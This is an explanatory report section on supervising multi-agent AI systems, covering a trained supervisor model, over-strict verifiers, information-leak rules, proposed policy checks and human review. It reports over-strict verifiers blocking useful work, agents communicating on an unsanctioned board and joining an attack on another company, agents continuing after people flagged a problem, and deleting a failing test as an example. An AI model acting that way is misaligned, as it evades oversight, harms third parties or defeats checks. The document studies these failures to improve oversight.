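Independent checks have had mixed results. Shen, Gong and colleagues built a supervisor that receives the overall goal and each message between five agents, and can add a note or reject the message. They first used an ordinary model, Qwen3 8B, which turned out to be another over-strict verifier. When it intervened at every hand-off, the agents' average score on seven sets of questions fell by 7.14 points on a 100-point scale, and the number of steps per question rose from 9.2 to 24.1.

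They then trained the same model on the results of its interventions. Starting from a point in an earlier run, they had it try several interventions, let the agents finish each time, and compared the scores with runs in which it did nothing. To teach the supervisor where to step in, they calculated:

priority = average of |score after an intervention − score without one|

Suppose the agents would score 0.4 without help, and three different notes lead to scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The scores change by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, ignoring direction, so the priority is the average, about 0.27. At another point, the score without help is 0.7 and the notes lead to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, which gives a priority of about 0.03. The formula counts harmful changes too, so a second part of the training teaches the model which notes raise the score.

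With the trained supervisor, the team scored 47.83, up from 42.49 without a supervisor, and needed 11.9 steps per question. The gains came mostly from questions that require several facts. On two sets of simpler questions, the trained supervisor lowered the score by about three points. The experiment measured correct answers, not drift, so some of the gain may come from having a stronger model involved.

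In tests with a single agent, intervening during the work helped more than checking the finished answer. An untrained checker lowered the average score by about one point, and a trained one raised it by about two. A supervisor trained to intervene during the work raised it by 6.66 points.

Li and colleagues found the same danger of excessive caution in their AgentLeak recordings. Their strictest rule removed all forbidden information, but also everything the final answer was allowed to contain. A more selective rule kept all the permitted information and left forbidden information in 1.7% of the runs set aside for testing.

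### Remedies still awaiting a test

Li and colleagues propose a much broader system than the one they tested. It would turn each safety rule into a signed record stating where the rule applies and when it expires. Before any risky action, a program would compare the action with the current rules and the agent's permissions. In the login example, the program would let an agent edit a file in the auth folder to fix a failing test, but stop the agent from deleting the test.

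This should work well for limits that a program can check. For example, one harness kept a team to its limit of 20 commands by refusing the 21st. It is less suited to an instruction such as "be careful with this data", which Li and colleagues acknowledge may still need human judgement. A program may also miss some of an action's effects.

Reid and colleagues recommend marking where each shared file came from and regularly checking facts against a source outside the team. A label such as "created by Claude Sonnet, no source" might have exposed the empty mailing list. They give no measurements for either remedy, and agents that accept one another's claims might also ignore the labels. Shen, Zhu and colleagues suggest adding agents that monitor an organisation's conduct, but leave this to future work.

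All these checks depend on covering every way agents can influence each other. In "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a July test had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 had joined an attack on another company.

Human review points are a common recommendation, but none of these studies measures how much drift they prevent. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can act faster than people can properly review their work. A reviewer who receives only a summary may also be unable to tell that it leaves out a limit. In the AI Village, people noticed the problem and pointed it out, but the agents went on searching. Human reviewers may therefore need the power to stop a run and correct its records.
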